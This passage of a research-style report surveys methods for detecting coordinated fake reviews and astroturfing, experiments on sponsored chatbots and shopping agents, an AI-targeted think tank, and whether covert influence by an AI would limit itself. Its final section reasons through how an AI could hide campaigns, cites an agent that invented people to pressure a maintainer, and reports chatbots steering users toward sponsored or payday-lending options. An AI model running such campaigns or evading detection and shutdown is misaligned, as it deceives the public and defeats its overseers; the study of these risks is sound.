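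False alarms also make it hard to estimate how common fake reviews are. Alma Economics applied a similar model to 2.1 million reviews on nine shopping sites popular in the UK and classed 11% to 15% of reviews in three common categories as fake. The best classifier from He and colleagues wrongly flagged 12% of honest products. If Alma's model wrongly flagged honest reviews at a similar rate, false alarms could account for much of its estimate.

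The method is also weakest when a product is new, because the product has few links to examine. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) points out that thousands of products appear every day, and that an organised group can quickly dominate a product's first reviews.

### Accounts that post in step

Political campaigns on social media leave a similar trace when their accounts act together. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the motives of the people running the accounts. Unlike genuine supporters, who care about the cause, hired ones want to get paid and do as little as they can get away with. They copy and paste, work office hours and go quiet at weekends.

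The researchers linked two accounts if they posted the same message, or repeatedly shared the same posts, within a minute of each other. They applied this rule to 33 large campaigns, nearly all of which Twitter had identified. On average, it found 74% of the accounts in each campaign. For the Russian campaign aimed at Americans around the 2016 election, it found more than 80%, while wrongly flagging about 1% of ordinary American users who tweeted about as often.

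Twitter might have found these campaigns by looking for the same pattern, which would make the test too easy. Schoch and colleagues therefore included a South Korean secret service campaign from 2012. Investigators got its account names from agents' laptops, so this list didn't depend on how the accounts behaved.

Crude repetition still exposes many suspect accounts. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, looked for identical wording among Chinese-language accounts that appeared in Japanese-language X between May 2024 and March 2026. They found 734,173 accounts that mostly posted the same text as other accounts, nearly all of it non-political. X had suspended 96.8% of them, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. The researchers caution that the suspension rate doesn't measure the accuracy of their method, because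 X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending accounts. The rate also doesn't show how many subtler campaigns the search missed.

Real people can also act alike, sometimes without any plan, as when a meme spreads. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish coordinated behaviour, meaning unusually similar actions, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour. They could identify only the first in their data on the UK's 2019 election, because the data did not show whether the accounts were authentic.

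Schoch and colleagues tested their rule on one genuine movement, a German campaign in which people encouraged others to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its members coordinated no more than random users did. But this was an easy case, because they wrote personal messages. If a charity openly asked its members to send a standard letter, they could send thousands of identical but sincere messages in an afternoon. A rule that looks for identical text would flag them, and only contacting the senders or the charity would show that the messages were sincere.

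### Adding up weak clues

Language models can express the same point in many ways, so a campaign no longer has to repeat itself word for word. Researchers have responded by combining many weak clues. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, in *Lost in Transformation*, found that even unreliable classifiers can reveal a campaign that spreads a lot of artificial content at once.

As with the ten endorsements, doubtful pieces of evidence can be strong together. Suppose a detector flags 54% of artificial messages and 46% of genuine ones, which makes it about as poor as the readers of the fine-tuned tweets and almost useless on a single message. An analyst runs it on batches of messages that are either all artificial or all genuine, and calls a batch artificial if the detector flags more than half of it. She will be right about 79% of the time with batches of 100, and more than 99% of the time with batches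 of 1,000.

Judging messages as a group with an AI detector only works if the detector's errors are independent. If it tends to mistake formal writing for AI writing, it will wrongly flag a batch of comments from lawyers, however large the batch. The analyst also has to know which messages belong to the same campaign, which is hard because campaign messages are mixed in with genuine posts.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) decides which messages to group by first estimating whether each one is artificial, then looking for concentrations of artificial messages over time, among particular users and around particular topics. This method recovered clear patterns from campaigns that Grimme had planted in real data. Applied to posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it showed increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. The election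 result can't be checked against a known answer, and some of the increase may have come from ordinary people who had started writing with AI.

Researchers can test a detector by planting fake campaigns, because they then know exactly what it should find. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) added AI-written campaigns about invented events to real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered conflicts in the Middle East. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting worked only on campaigns that left the trace they were looking for. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better, finding every campaign that posted heavily, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

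The detector did badly on quiet campaigns. It still ranked their channels above most ordinary ones, but the ten channels it ranked most suspicious included, on average, at most one from the campaign. In the hardest case, catching eight of the ten campaign channels meant wrongly flagging about a sixth of the ordinary channels, or roughly 30.

These mistakes affected some groups more than others. In that case the detector flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact figures mean little. But a plausible cause of the difference is that channels that relay the same sources resemble one another whether or not anyone directs them. A platform that relied on such a detector could unintentionally punish some political communities much more than others.

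Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which AI wrote the ordinary posts as well as the campaign's. Every detector failed there, mainly because the ordinary channels sounded so alike that the campaign didn't stand out. The simulation exaggerates this problem, since its channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones, but real posts could also become more alike as more people write with AI. Some ordinary channels in the simulation picked up the campaign's stories and repeated them in their own words. The detector flagged many of these channels too, although they weren't part of the campaign.

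For now, examining whole campaigns has an advantage over judging single messages. A sponsor can make any one message look natural, but a campaign has to repeat the same point many times to create the impression of a crowd, and the repetition leaves more evidence to find.

### From the campaign to the sponsor

None of these methods identifies the sponsor. A cluster of accounts that post in sync might belong to a company, a government, a contractor with several clients or an enthusiast with spare time. Some of the evidence that could distinguish between them is private. Twitter said it also used information from law enforcement and other companies, along with data only it held, such as the internet addresses people logged in from. Those addresses show where someone connected, but not who paid them.

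Technical clues can also point to a tool instead of a person. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) investigates which language model wrote an AI-driven campaign's material, using repeated text and leaked instructions to the model. Knowing the model would do little to identify the sponsor, because many people can use the same one.

Viral claims can blame a familiar suspect on evidence that doesn't hold up. In October 2026, Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined viral claims that strikes on data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots. The claims involved supporters of Donald Trump, the German party AfD and Reform UK. Graphika, which analyses online networks, found no notable decline in activity. This removes the evidence people were citing, but it doesn't prove that none of the accounts were Russian, because a campaign could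 run from other servers.

Investigators need evidence about money or instructions to show that somebody paid. He et al. had unusually direct evidence because they saw the sellers' requests on Facebook. In the South Korean case, the laptops tied the accounts to the agents who ran them. Journalists have relied on campaign-finance filings, agency records, leaked memos and participants who talked.

These sources vary in what they can prove. A memo to creators shows what a sponsor wanted them to say, but not whether they were sincere. A filing shows who paid whom and how much, but it may describe the work only as "social media consulting", as with Elon Musk's committee. The tracking links in the posts about selling Nvidia's chips to China led reporters to a marketing firm, but finding out which of its clients had paid would have required the firm's contracts or invoices, or somebody willing to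 talk about them.

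## Does disclosure still work when an AI recommends or buys?

Disclosure is less effective when the endorser is a chatbot that can argue for the product. In the main experiment, people who knew that a chatbot was promoting certain books still chose one of them more than half the time. AI agents that shop for people count a "Sponsored" tag against a product, but unlabelled praise from the seller easily sways them. And when an AI summarises what other people have written, the reader may never see a disclosure on the original page.

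### A chatbot that works for the sponsor

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored.

Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five language models. For one group, the chatbot listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For three other groups, it was told to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

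| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed a sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

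Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The overall score is the average of these.

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the persuading chatbot added about 41 percentage points. The warning and labels reduced that by fewer than 6 points, which could be due to chance. Given the margins of error, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, but most of the chatbot's influence would still remain. The comparison isn't perfect, because the group with labels took part about two weeks after the group without them.

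Telling the chatbots to hide their intent made it harder to detect but cut the effect by about half. They hid it mainly by toning down their sales talk. Even without that instruction, only 22% of people noticed any bias, though those who did usually named the right books.

The group that saw labels scored low even though the labels identified the promotions. This may be because the survey asked about bias, and some people may not have thought of an openly labelled promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice.

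At the end, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book hardly changed in the search group but fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, where roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so the researchers' explanation must have added something the labels had not conveyed.

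### Why a good argument can survive a label

A chatbot gives reasons for its recommendations, so people don't have to rely only on its apparent sincerity. If someone asks for a short mystery set in Scotland and the chatbot describes one, the description is just as accurate if a publisher paid for the recommendation. But the payment affects which reasons the chatbot includes, and a "sponsored" label on the book doesn't show which ones it left out.

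The chatbots in the experiment rarely made things up. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and they were much more likely to link it to the reader's tastes. They also added caveats to rival books or described them flatly. These two tactics predicted whether people chose a sponsored book better than any kind of praise did. This is only a correlation, since the models adapted their tactics to each conversation.

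Suppose two thrillers each have two strengths and two weaknesses. A chatbot accurately describes both strengths of the sponsored one and both weaknesses of the other. A careful reader sees the "Sponsored" label and ignores all the praise. But she still has two criticisms of the rival in mind and none of the sponsored book, because the criticisms had no label.

Some chatbots even used the sponsorship label as a selling point, presenting it as a sign of quality. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so sponsorship couldn't indicate quality here, though economists have argued that visible spending can.

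Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were on average as good as the others, so participants also lost little by following the chatbot. All the books in the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites and were priced between $2.99 and $10. People might pay more attention to a label when the sponsored product is expensive or worse than the alternatives.

### When the sponsored option is a bad deal

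Chatbots will also recommend a sponsored option that is plainly worse for the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated experiments that Addison Wu and colleagues had run on 23 language models. The model played a booking assistant on a travel site, and its instructions mentioned a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. It could offer two similar flights to Mumbai, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700.

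Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. Two older OpenAI models averaged 53%. When the traveller asked to book the cheaper flight, the ten models still brought up the sponsored one 42% of the time, and in most of those cases they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. A platform that wants users to know about payments should therefore probably add the label itself rather than rely on the model to do it.

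In another test, the researchers instructed the assistant to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial trouble. The ten models promoted the lenders in 96% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. The researchers counted any mention of a listed lender as promotion, even a negative one. They estimated the resulting error at below 2%, but they checked only 30 replies, which is too few to be sure.

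When travellers asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the share of recommendations going to the expensive sponsored flight fell from 47% to 1% in the ten open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI ones. Unlike a label, a table restores the information that a one-sided pitch leaves out, so the sponsored flight looks bad next to one at half the price.

The remedy depends on users knowing to ask for it, and it may work less well in a real shop. Here the model was given only two flights to compare. With thousands of products, it would also have to choose which ones to put in the table, and it could leave out the best rival.

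### Warning people about an AI's motives

A warning can help people resist a chatbot if it explains how the chatbot might mislead them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning said that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

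Participants gave their opinion on a political topic before and after talking to an AI that tried to persuade them. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 topics in the second. Without a warning, opinions moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale toward the AI's position. Warnings reduced this shift by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%.

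The second experiment also tested a warning that named the AI's goal, for example that it had been instructed to make the participant agree that the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties. This warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. The difference could easily be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Naming the goal may have added little because anyone could tell which side the AI was on after a reply or two.

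The 48% figure could be too low or too high. The AI argued against almost everyone's starting opinion, and people with strong opinions tend to give slightly milder answers the second time anyway. So some of the 8-point change probably wasn't persuasion, in which case the warnings prevented more than half of the real effect. But people who have just read about manipulation may not want to admit that an AI changed their mind, which would make the warnings look more effective than they were.

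The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall. This is encouraging, because notices about fake reviews did make shoppers slightly more suspicious of reviews in general. It also supports Pfau's finding that a general warning can help, and counts against later experiments in which only rebutting the exact arguments worked.

The warnings in the book experiment had a much smaller effect. One possible reason is that they only said the chatbot would promote some products. Orchinik and Rand's told people to expect one-sided information, which is what the book chatbots gave. Another is that people defending a political opinion have a reason to look for flaws in the AI's case, while someone choosing a novel usually has no favourite to defend. Giving book buyers the political warning would help distinguish between these explanations.

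### AI agents that do the shopping

A shopper may overlook a small grey label, but an AI agent can read all the text on a page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how three agents responded to labels in a mock shop that displayed eight products at a time. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags, then asked each agent to buy something that would suit a typical person.

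The table shows what would happen to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last row combines the researchers' estimates for the tag and for a place in the top row.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
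| "Sponsored" tag and a move from the bottom row to the top | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

The agents discounted advertising only slightly. Sponsors usually pay for a better position, along with getting the sponsored tag, and for two of the three agents the position helped far more than the tag hurt. Telling the agents to ignore position did not substantially reduce this bias.

All three agents strongly favoured "Overall Pick", a tag that marks the shop's own recommendation. Favouring it makes sense if the shop chooses its picks honestly. But a shop that earns commission has an interest in what people buy, and an agent can't tell from the tag whether a seller paid for it.

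Sellers can also influence agents without any tag. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a few raised it by more than 20 points.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much money a single sentence of praise is worth. They offered each AI model two closely matched products, added the sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows how much more three of the models would pay for headphones with the added praise.

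| Sentence in the seller's description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| A best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| The number one best-seller, chosen by over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

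So a seller of $100 headphones could add four words about audio experts and charge GPT-4o's user almost $20 more. But the same sentence on a coffee machine would let the seller charge GPT-4o's user only about 2% more. Claude Sonnet's figures are low partly because it reacted very strongly to price, so they don't prove that it discounted the claims.

The researchers told the models nothing to suggest that the claims were false, and a product with 100,000 buyers may well be better than one with few. But the seller wrote the claim and could have typed any number, so it is weak evidence unless somebody checks it. Together, the two studies suggest that agents could push sellers away from labelled advertising, which slightly reduces their credibility, and towards unlabelled claims, which increase it a lot.

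### Agents that can spot bad advice but follow it

Newer models don't reliably resist bad advice either, even when they can recognise it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models released in or just before 2026 on tasks where another AI gave them advice. In the shopping task, the model had to pick the best of four real online listings for the same kind of item and avoid a scam. The adviser either helped or tried to steer it towards a bad choice.

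Misleading advice lowered the success rate in the shopping task by 46 percentage points on average. The researchers then asked the models to rate how useful following the advice would be, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across all the tasks, harmful advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. The models' ratings distinguished harmful advice from helpful advice, but the models often followed the harmful advice when they weren't prompted to rate it. People can likewise fail to use their persuasion knowledge when nothing prompts them to.

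A short reminder that the advice might be manipulative recovered 25 points in the shopping task. A more elaborate method recovered 45. It asked the model separately what the adviser wanted, how good that action would be and what the model would do without advice, then weighed the answers. But both methods made the models discount good advice too heavily, and across all tasks the models lost 16 to 17 points when the adviser was honest. The shopping figures are rough because that task used only ten sets of listings.

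This experiment shows that some agents accept suggestions with little scrutiny. But the adviser was a stranger trying to do harm, while an ordinary sponsor wants to sell a product that may be good, so a typical advertisement would probably do much less damage.

Developers have already replaced many of the models in these studies.

| Study | Models tested | Superseded by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
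| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b | All |
| Maier and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, including three from Qwen | At least the OpenAI and Qwen models |
| Orchinik and Rand | GPT-4.1, Grok 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
| Allouah and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | All |
| Buecheler and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, Nova Micro, Llama 3.3 70B and Jev | At least the two OpenAI models |
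| Robinson and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B | At least the OpenAI and Anthropic models |

The exact percentages will be different for current models, but the problem may not disappear as models improve. Robinson and colleagues found no reliable link between how well a model did a task alone and how well it did with a misleading adviser.

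### Summaries that favour fake reviews

Many people now read an AI's summary of reviews instead of the reviews. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, a preliminary draft by Zhai and Ching (2026), explains why Amazon's summaries give fake reviews too much weight. Amazon's software first finds the themes that reviewers mention most often. It then works out whether opinion on each theme is positive, using only the reviews that mention it. Paid reviewers who don't know a product well tend to write about general merits such as quality or ease of use, so their reviews resemble one another and fit the common themes. Genuine customers are more likely to describe something particular to them, which the summary leaves out.

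In Zhai and Ching's data, the average fake review mentioned 0.40 of the themes that Amazon displayed for the product, and the average genuine review mentioned 0.21. If a product had 20 fake reviews and 80 genuine ones, the fakes would produce about 8 mentions and the genuine reviews about 17. The fakes would then supply almost a third of the material for the summary, but only a fifth of the star rating, which counts every review once.

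Similar wording across reviews can help investigators find a campaign, but an AI that recommends or buys products treats it as a sign that customers agree. A sponsor whose reviews would look suspicious side by side may therefore benefit when shoppers rely on the AI instead of comparing the reviews themselves.

Zhai and Ching also found signs of an effect on sales. After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, products with suspicious reviews rose by about 20% in the sales rankings on average, while products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely have fake reviews, fell by about 10%. This evidence is weaker than the count of themes because Zhai and Ching relied on a commercial website's grades to identify suspicious products, and those products may have differed from Amazon's own in other ways that affected sales.

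### A think tank that writes for chatbots

A sponsor can also publish material mainly for AI systems to find. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that looks like an American think tank, published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game* (2026). Its reports deal with Israel, Gaza and antisemitism. Gault (2026) reported in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* that Piro, an American advertising firm, runs the site and that Israel pays for it.

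Several details suggest that the reports are meant for chatbots. Every headline is a question a person might ask a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?". The site includes a file that helps language models read it, and Piro sells a service for shaping how AI systems tell a client's story. Gault checked three of the reports with a detection tool, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written.

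Hanover says that a notice at the foot of every page names the firm responsible for distributing the material, and that each report is on file with the US Justice Department, so it isn't a simple case of hidden payment. AIthropology Lab's *Manufacturing the source to manufacture the answer* (2026) traces the payments from Israel's government advertising agency through the German branch of the advertising company Havas Media to Piro. It also reports that Hanover has no publicly identifiable staff and doesn't seem to exist as a legal entity. Hanover maintains that its funder does not choose topics, review drafts or approve conclusions. Outsiders have no way to check this, but if it is true, Hanover is not quite a front group, because its sponsor doesn't direct its work.

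It is unclear whether the reports have influenced anyone. Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have all cited material from the campaign, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026). A chatbot may cite a page to disagree with it, so a citation doesn't prove that the chatbot adopted the claim. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) mentions critics who think the strategy may shape chatbots' answers. But in Wullman's Hebrew report for Ynet (2026), officials concede that the results are still far from impressive, and *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) also portrays the wider effort as struggling.

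A Russia-linked operation built a similar institute with ChatGPT and listed real experts who had never agreed to take part. Its posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. But readership is a poor measure of success for material aimed at chatbots, because a report that no human reads could still supply a sentence in an answer that thousands of people see.

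### How a claim loses its source

A disclosure on the original page can fail to reach someone who gets the information from a chatbot. When someone asks a question, the chatbot's search tool looks for passages that seem to answer it, and a report with nearly the same question as its headline is a good match. The tool may pass along only the relevant paragraphs, without the notice at the foot of the page. Even if the model receives the notice, it may leave it out of a short answer. The reader then sees a claim in the chatbot's own words, perhaps with a link to the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a name that doesn't suggest a government is involved.

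Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If she sees it beside a notice naming a funder who would publish it whether or not it was true, she should stay at 50%. If she hears it from a chatbot that she trusts as much as the honest endorser in the earlier example, she will move to 80%, because the chatbot has no stake in the claim and she has no reason to suspect that its source did.

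Restating a claim can also hide that several sources are really one. A chatbot that finds five Hanover reports might write that "several analyses" reach the same conclusion. If journalists or bloggers repeat the answer, another chatbot may later find their articles and treat them as further support. One Hanover report makes a similar objection to its opponents' evidence, calling agreement among several organisations "a count of assertions, not a change in the kind of evidence available". That objection applies to 124 reports from one publisher, whether or not it is fair to those organisations.

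The result resembles the sleeper effect, except that the reader never learns the source, so she cannot be reminded of it. A newspaper exposé of Hanover would help her only if she knew that her answer had come from there.

Links in the answer may let her trace the claim, if she follows them and reads to the bottom of the page. If a developer trains a model on the reports, she may not be able to trace it at all, because a model usually can't identify which documents it learned something from.

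A chatbot could also make disclosure work better. Few people would look up a think tank in a Justice Department register, but software could do it in seconds and put the funder's name next to the claim. The models that Robinson and colleagues tested often failed to question advice until prompted, so developers would probably have to build in this check.

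## Would bought influence limit itself for an AI acting at scale?

Bought influence would probably limit itself only in part, and far more for an AI that needs lasting trust than for one that needs to win a single vote or sale. The argument that it would limit itself has three steps:

1. Every purchase adds a person or an account that could give the scheme away, so exposure becomes more likely as the campaign grows.
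2. After one exposure, people discount everything else from the same sponsor.
3. People also become more suspicious of endorsements in general, which lowers the value of the next purchase.

A sponsor that kept buying would eventually pay for praise that nobody believed. Each step in this argument is plausible but has gaps, and some of those gaps are larger for an AI than for a human sponsor.

### More accomplices, more leaks

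Suppose an AI hires 1,000 people to praise something, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing the scheme. The chance that they all keep quiet for a year is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of exposure is about 63%. With 100 people it would be about 10%, and with 2,000 about 86%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how often paid endorsers expose these schemes.

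Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to estimate how long conspiracies can last. He based his leak rates on three secrets that insiders had revealed: the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. His estimated rates are much lower than 0.1%, so a scheme with 1,000 accomplices would be expected to stay secret much longer.

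| Yearly chance that each accomplice leaks | Chance of exposure within a year | Time until exposure is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.4% | About 170 years |
| 0.025% (his highest estimate) | 22% | Almost 3 years |
| 0.1% (illustrative) | 63% | About 8 months |

(Grimes's own formula would turn the 63% into 47%, because it treats the yearly probability of a leak as if it were the average number of leaks.)

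Grimes's lowest estimate doesn't support his conclusion that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". However, he chose his numbers to favour the conspirators, for example by counting all 30,000 of the security agency's staff as sharing the secret, when far fewer probably knew. His cases also involved career officials, many of them bound by secrecy rules, and an influencer who takes a stranger's money is presumably more likely to talk. On the other hand, he used only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more common than they are.

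Recruiting accomplices also creates witnesses. When NewsGuard offered influencers money for a secret endorsement, 35% said they were interested. At that rate, an AI would have to approach about 2,900 people to find 1,000 accomplices. The other 1,900 could also reveal the offer, and they would have less reason to keep quiet because they hadn't taken any money.

But a leak doesn't always lead to the sponsor. Grimes assumes that any leak ends the conspiracy. An influencer hired through an agency, however, may not know who is paying. Reporters traced the posts about selling Nvidia's chips to China only as far as a marketing firm. If the firm's client had been an AI using a shell company, the influencers would have had even less to tell them.

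### When AI accounts replace people

An AI could avoid most leaks by people if it ran the fake supporters' accounts itself, because there would be no employees to expose the campaign out of resentment or guilt. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, similarly argues that leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer need to win human supporters.

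If even one of the AI systems in a scheme prefers to cooperate with people, it can still report the rest. Copies of the same model might be less likely to report one another, since they would tend to make the same choice.

AI accounts can also expose a campaign through what they share, such as servers, payment methods or a style of writing. Suppose each of 1,000 accounts has a 0.1% chance per year of being identified as fake. The chance that at least one is identified in a year is again 63%. If all the accounts are linked, that discovery exposes them all, and the expected loss is about 630 accounts a year. If they form 20 unconnected groups of 50, a discovery exposes only one group, and the expected loss falls to about 49.

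Separating the groups makes them less persuasive, because a crowd is more convincing when its members support one another. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small social network in which 10 AI agents promoted a political candidate to 40 others. Nobody told the ten how to coordinate. When they knew who their teammates were, they coordinated almost as closely as when they held regular discussions and voted on strategy. But as coordination increased, their messages became more alike and their sharing of posts became more synchronized, both patterns that investigators look for.

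Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect such traces to become fainter. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying their tone, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human oversight. These agents could vary their slang and posting times, and might learn to imitate the statistical patterns of a genuine movement. The researchers think monitoring would make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, though it wouldn't stop every swarm.

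The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one small attempt to fake support. In July 2026, an AI agent in an AISI test invented people to press a software maintainer into accepting its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI's security monitoring found the agent without anyone informing on it.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence yet that large autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed campaigns to come first, in which people supply local knowledge and credible accounts while AI supplies volume, translation and variety. The people involved in such a campaign could still expose it.

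### One exposure doesn't always spread

After an exposure, people can discount a sponsor's other endorsements only if they know which endorsements the sponsor bought. Ten endorsements from one known sponsor are worth very little, as the earlier calculation showed. But if reporters unmask 50 accounts without learning who ran them, readers can't tell whether the next enthusiastic account has the same sponsor, so they can only become a little more suspicious of everybody.

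Starting again under a new name costs an AI almost nothing, although accounts with long histories and many followers take time to replace.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that language models don't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from deceiving. But the company behind a model does have a reputation. If investigators traced a campaign to a particular model, people could reasonably distrust every copy of it, including those giving honest advice to millions of users. The damage would spread much further than it does from one dishonest influencer.

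An AI whose campaign is exposed could lose more than its credibility. Walmart went on campaigning after reporters exposed its front group, but an AI's developer may be able to switch it off. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a study of whether AI systems might permanently disempower humanity, calls this "correction". Its example of an easy correction is a lab that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. The threat of a shutdown is probably a stronger deterrent than the loss of credibility, as long as somebody who still controls the AI can trace the campaign to it. The study also warns that more capable systems will be better at predicting which behaviour people will detect, so a capable AI might run only the campaigns that people were unlikely to notice.

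### Two months or five years

How long a campaign has to stay secret matters at least as much as how many people know about it. If 1,000 accomplices each have a 0.1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance of exposure is about 8% a month. Suppose it is slightly higher, at 10%.

| Length of the campaign | Chance that it stays hidden throughout |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 81% |
| 6 months | 53% |
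| 1 year | 28% |
| 2 years | 8% |
| 5 years | 0.2% |

A sponsor that wants to win one vote might accept a 19% risk, especially since officials rarely reverse a decision when the exposure comes late. But if it wants people to rely on it for years, it should expect to lose their trust at some point, possibly after spending a great deal to build it.

The 10% is illustrative, and the five-year figure depends much more on the details than the two-month one. The calculation assumes that the chance of exposure next month doesn't depend on how long the secret has lasted, a property that *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* calls "memoryless". But real schemes differ in how well their sponsors hide them. Suppose half have a 20% monthly chance of exposure and nobody ever finds the other half. The average chance in the first month is still 10%, and 82% of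 the schemes stay hidden for two months, but 50% stay hidden for five years. The risk could instead grow over time, since old posts often remain online for better detectors to examine.

An AI could try to get around the limit by running many short campaigns under different names. If each lasts two months and nothing links them, about 24 out of 30 will stay hidden, whereas a single campaign of the same total length, five years, will almost certainly fail. But this works only for influence that doesn't depend on a reputation, because people can't come to trust a name that disappears after two months.

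### Messages too cheap to stop

Suspicion makes each message less effective, but a sponsor will keep sending messages as long as they bring in more than they cost. Suppose a post earns its sponsor $50 by persuading people to buy something. If suspicion removes 90% of the effect, the post earns $5. The sponsor would then lose money on a creator who charges $10 a video, the price first offered to some of those who posted for Steyer. A post that an AI writes for 1 cent would stay profitable until suspicion had removed 99.98% of its effect.

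Using AI also doesn't have to make the messages worse. Schroeder, Lutscher and their co-authors cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment.

Cheap messages don't give a sponsor unlimited influence, however. Doubling the number of messages increases their total effect only if each one keeps more than half of its previous effect. People also have limited time to read, so cheaper writing doesn't by itself make their attention easier to get.

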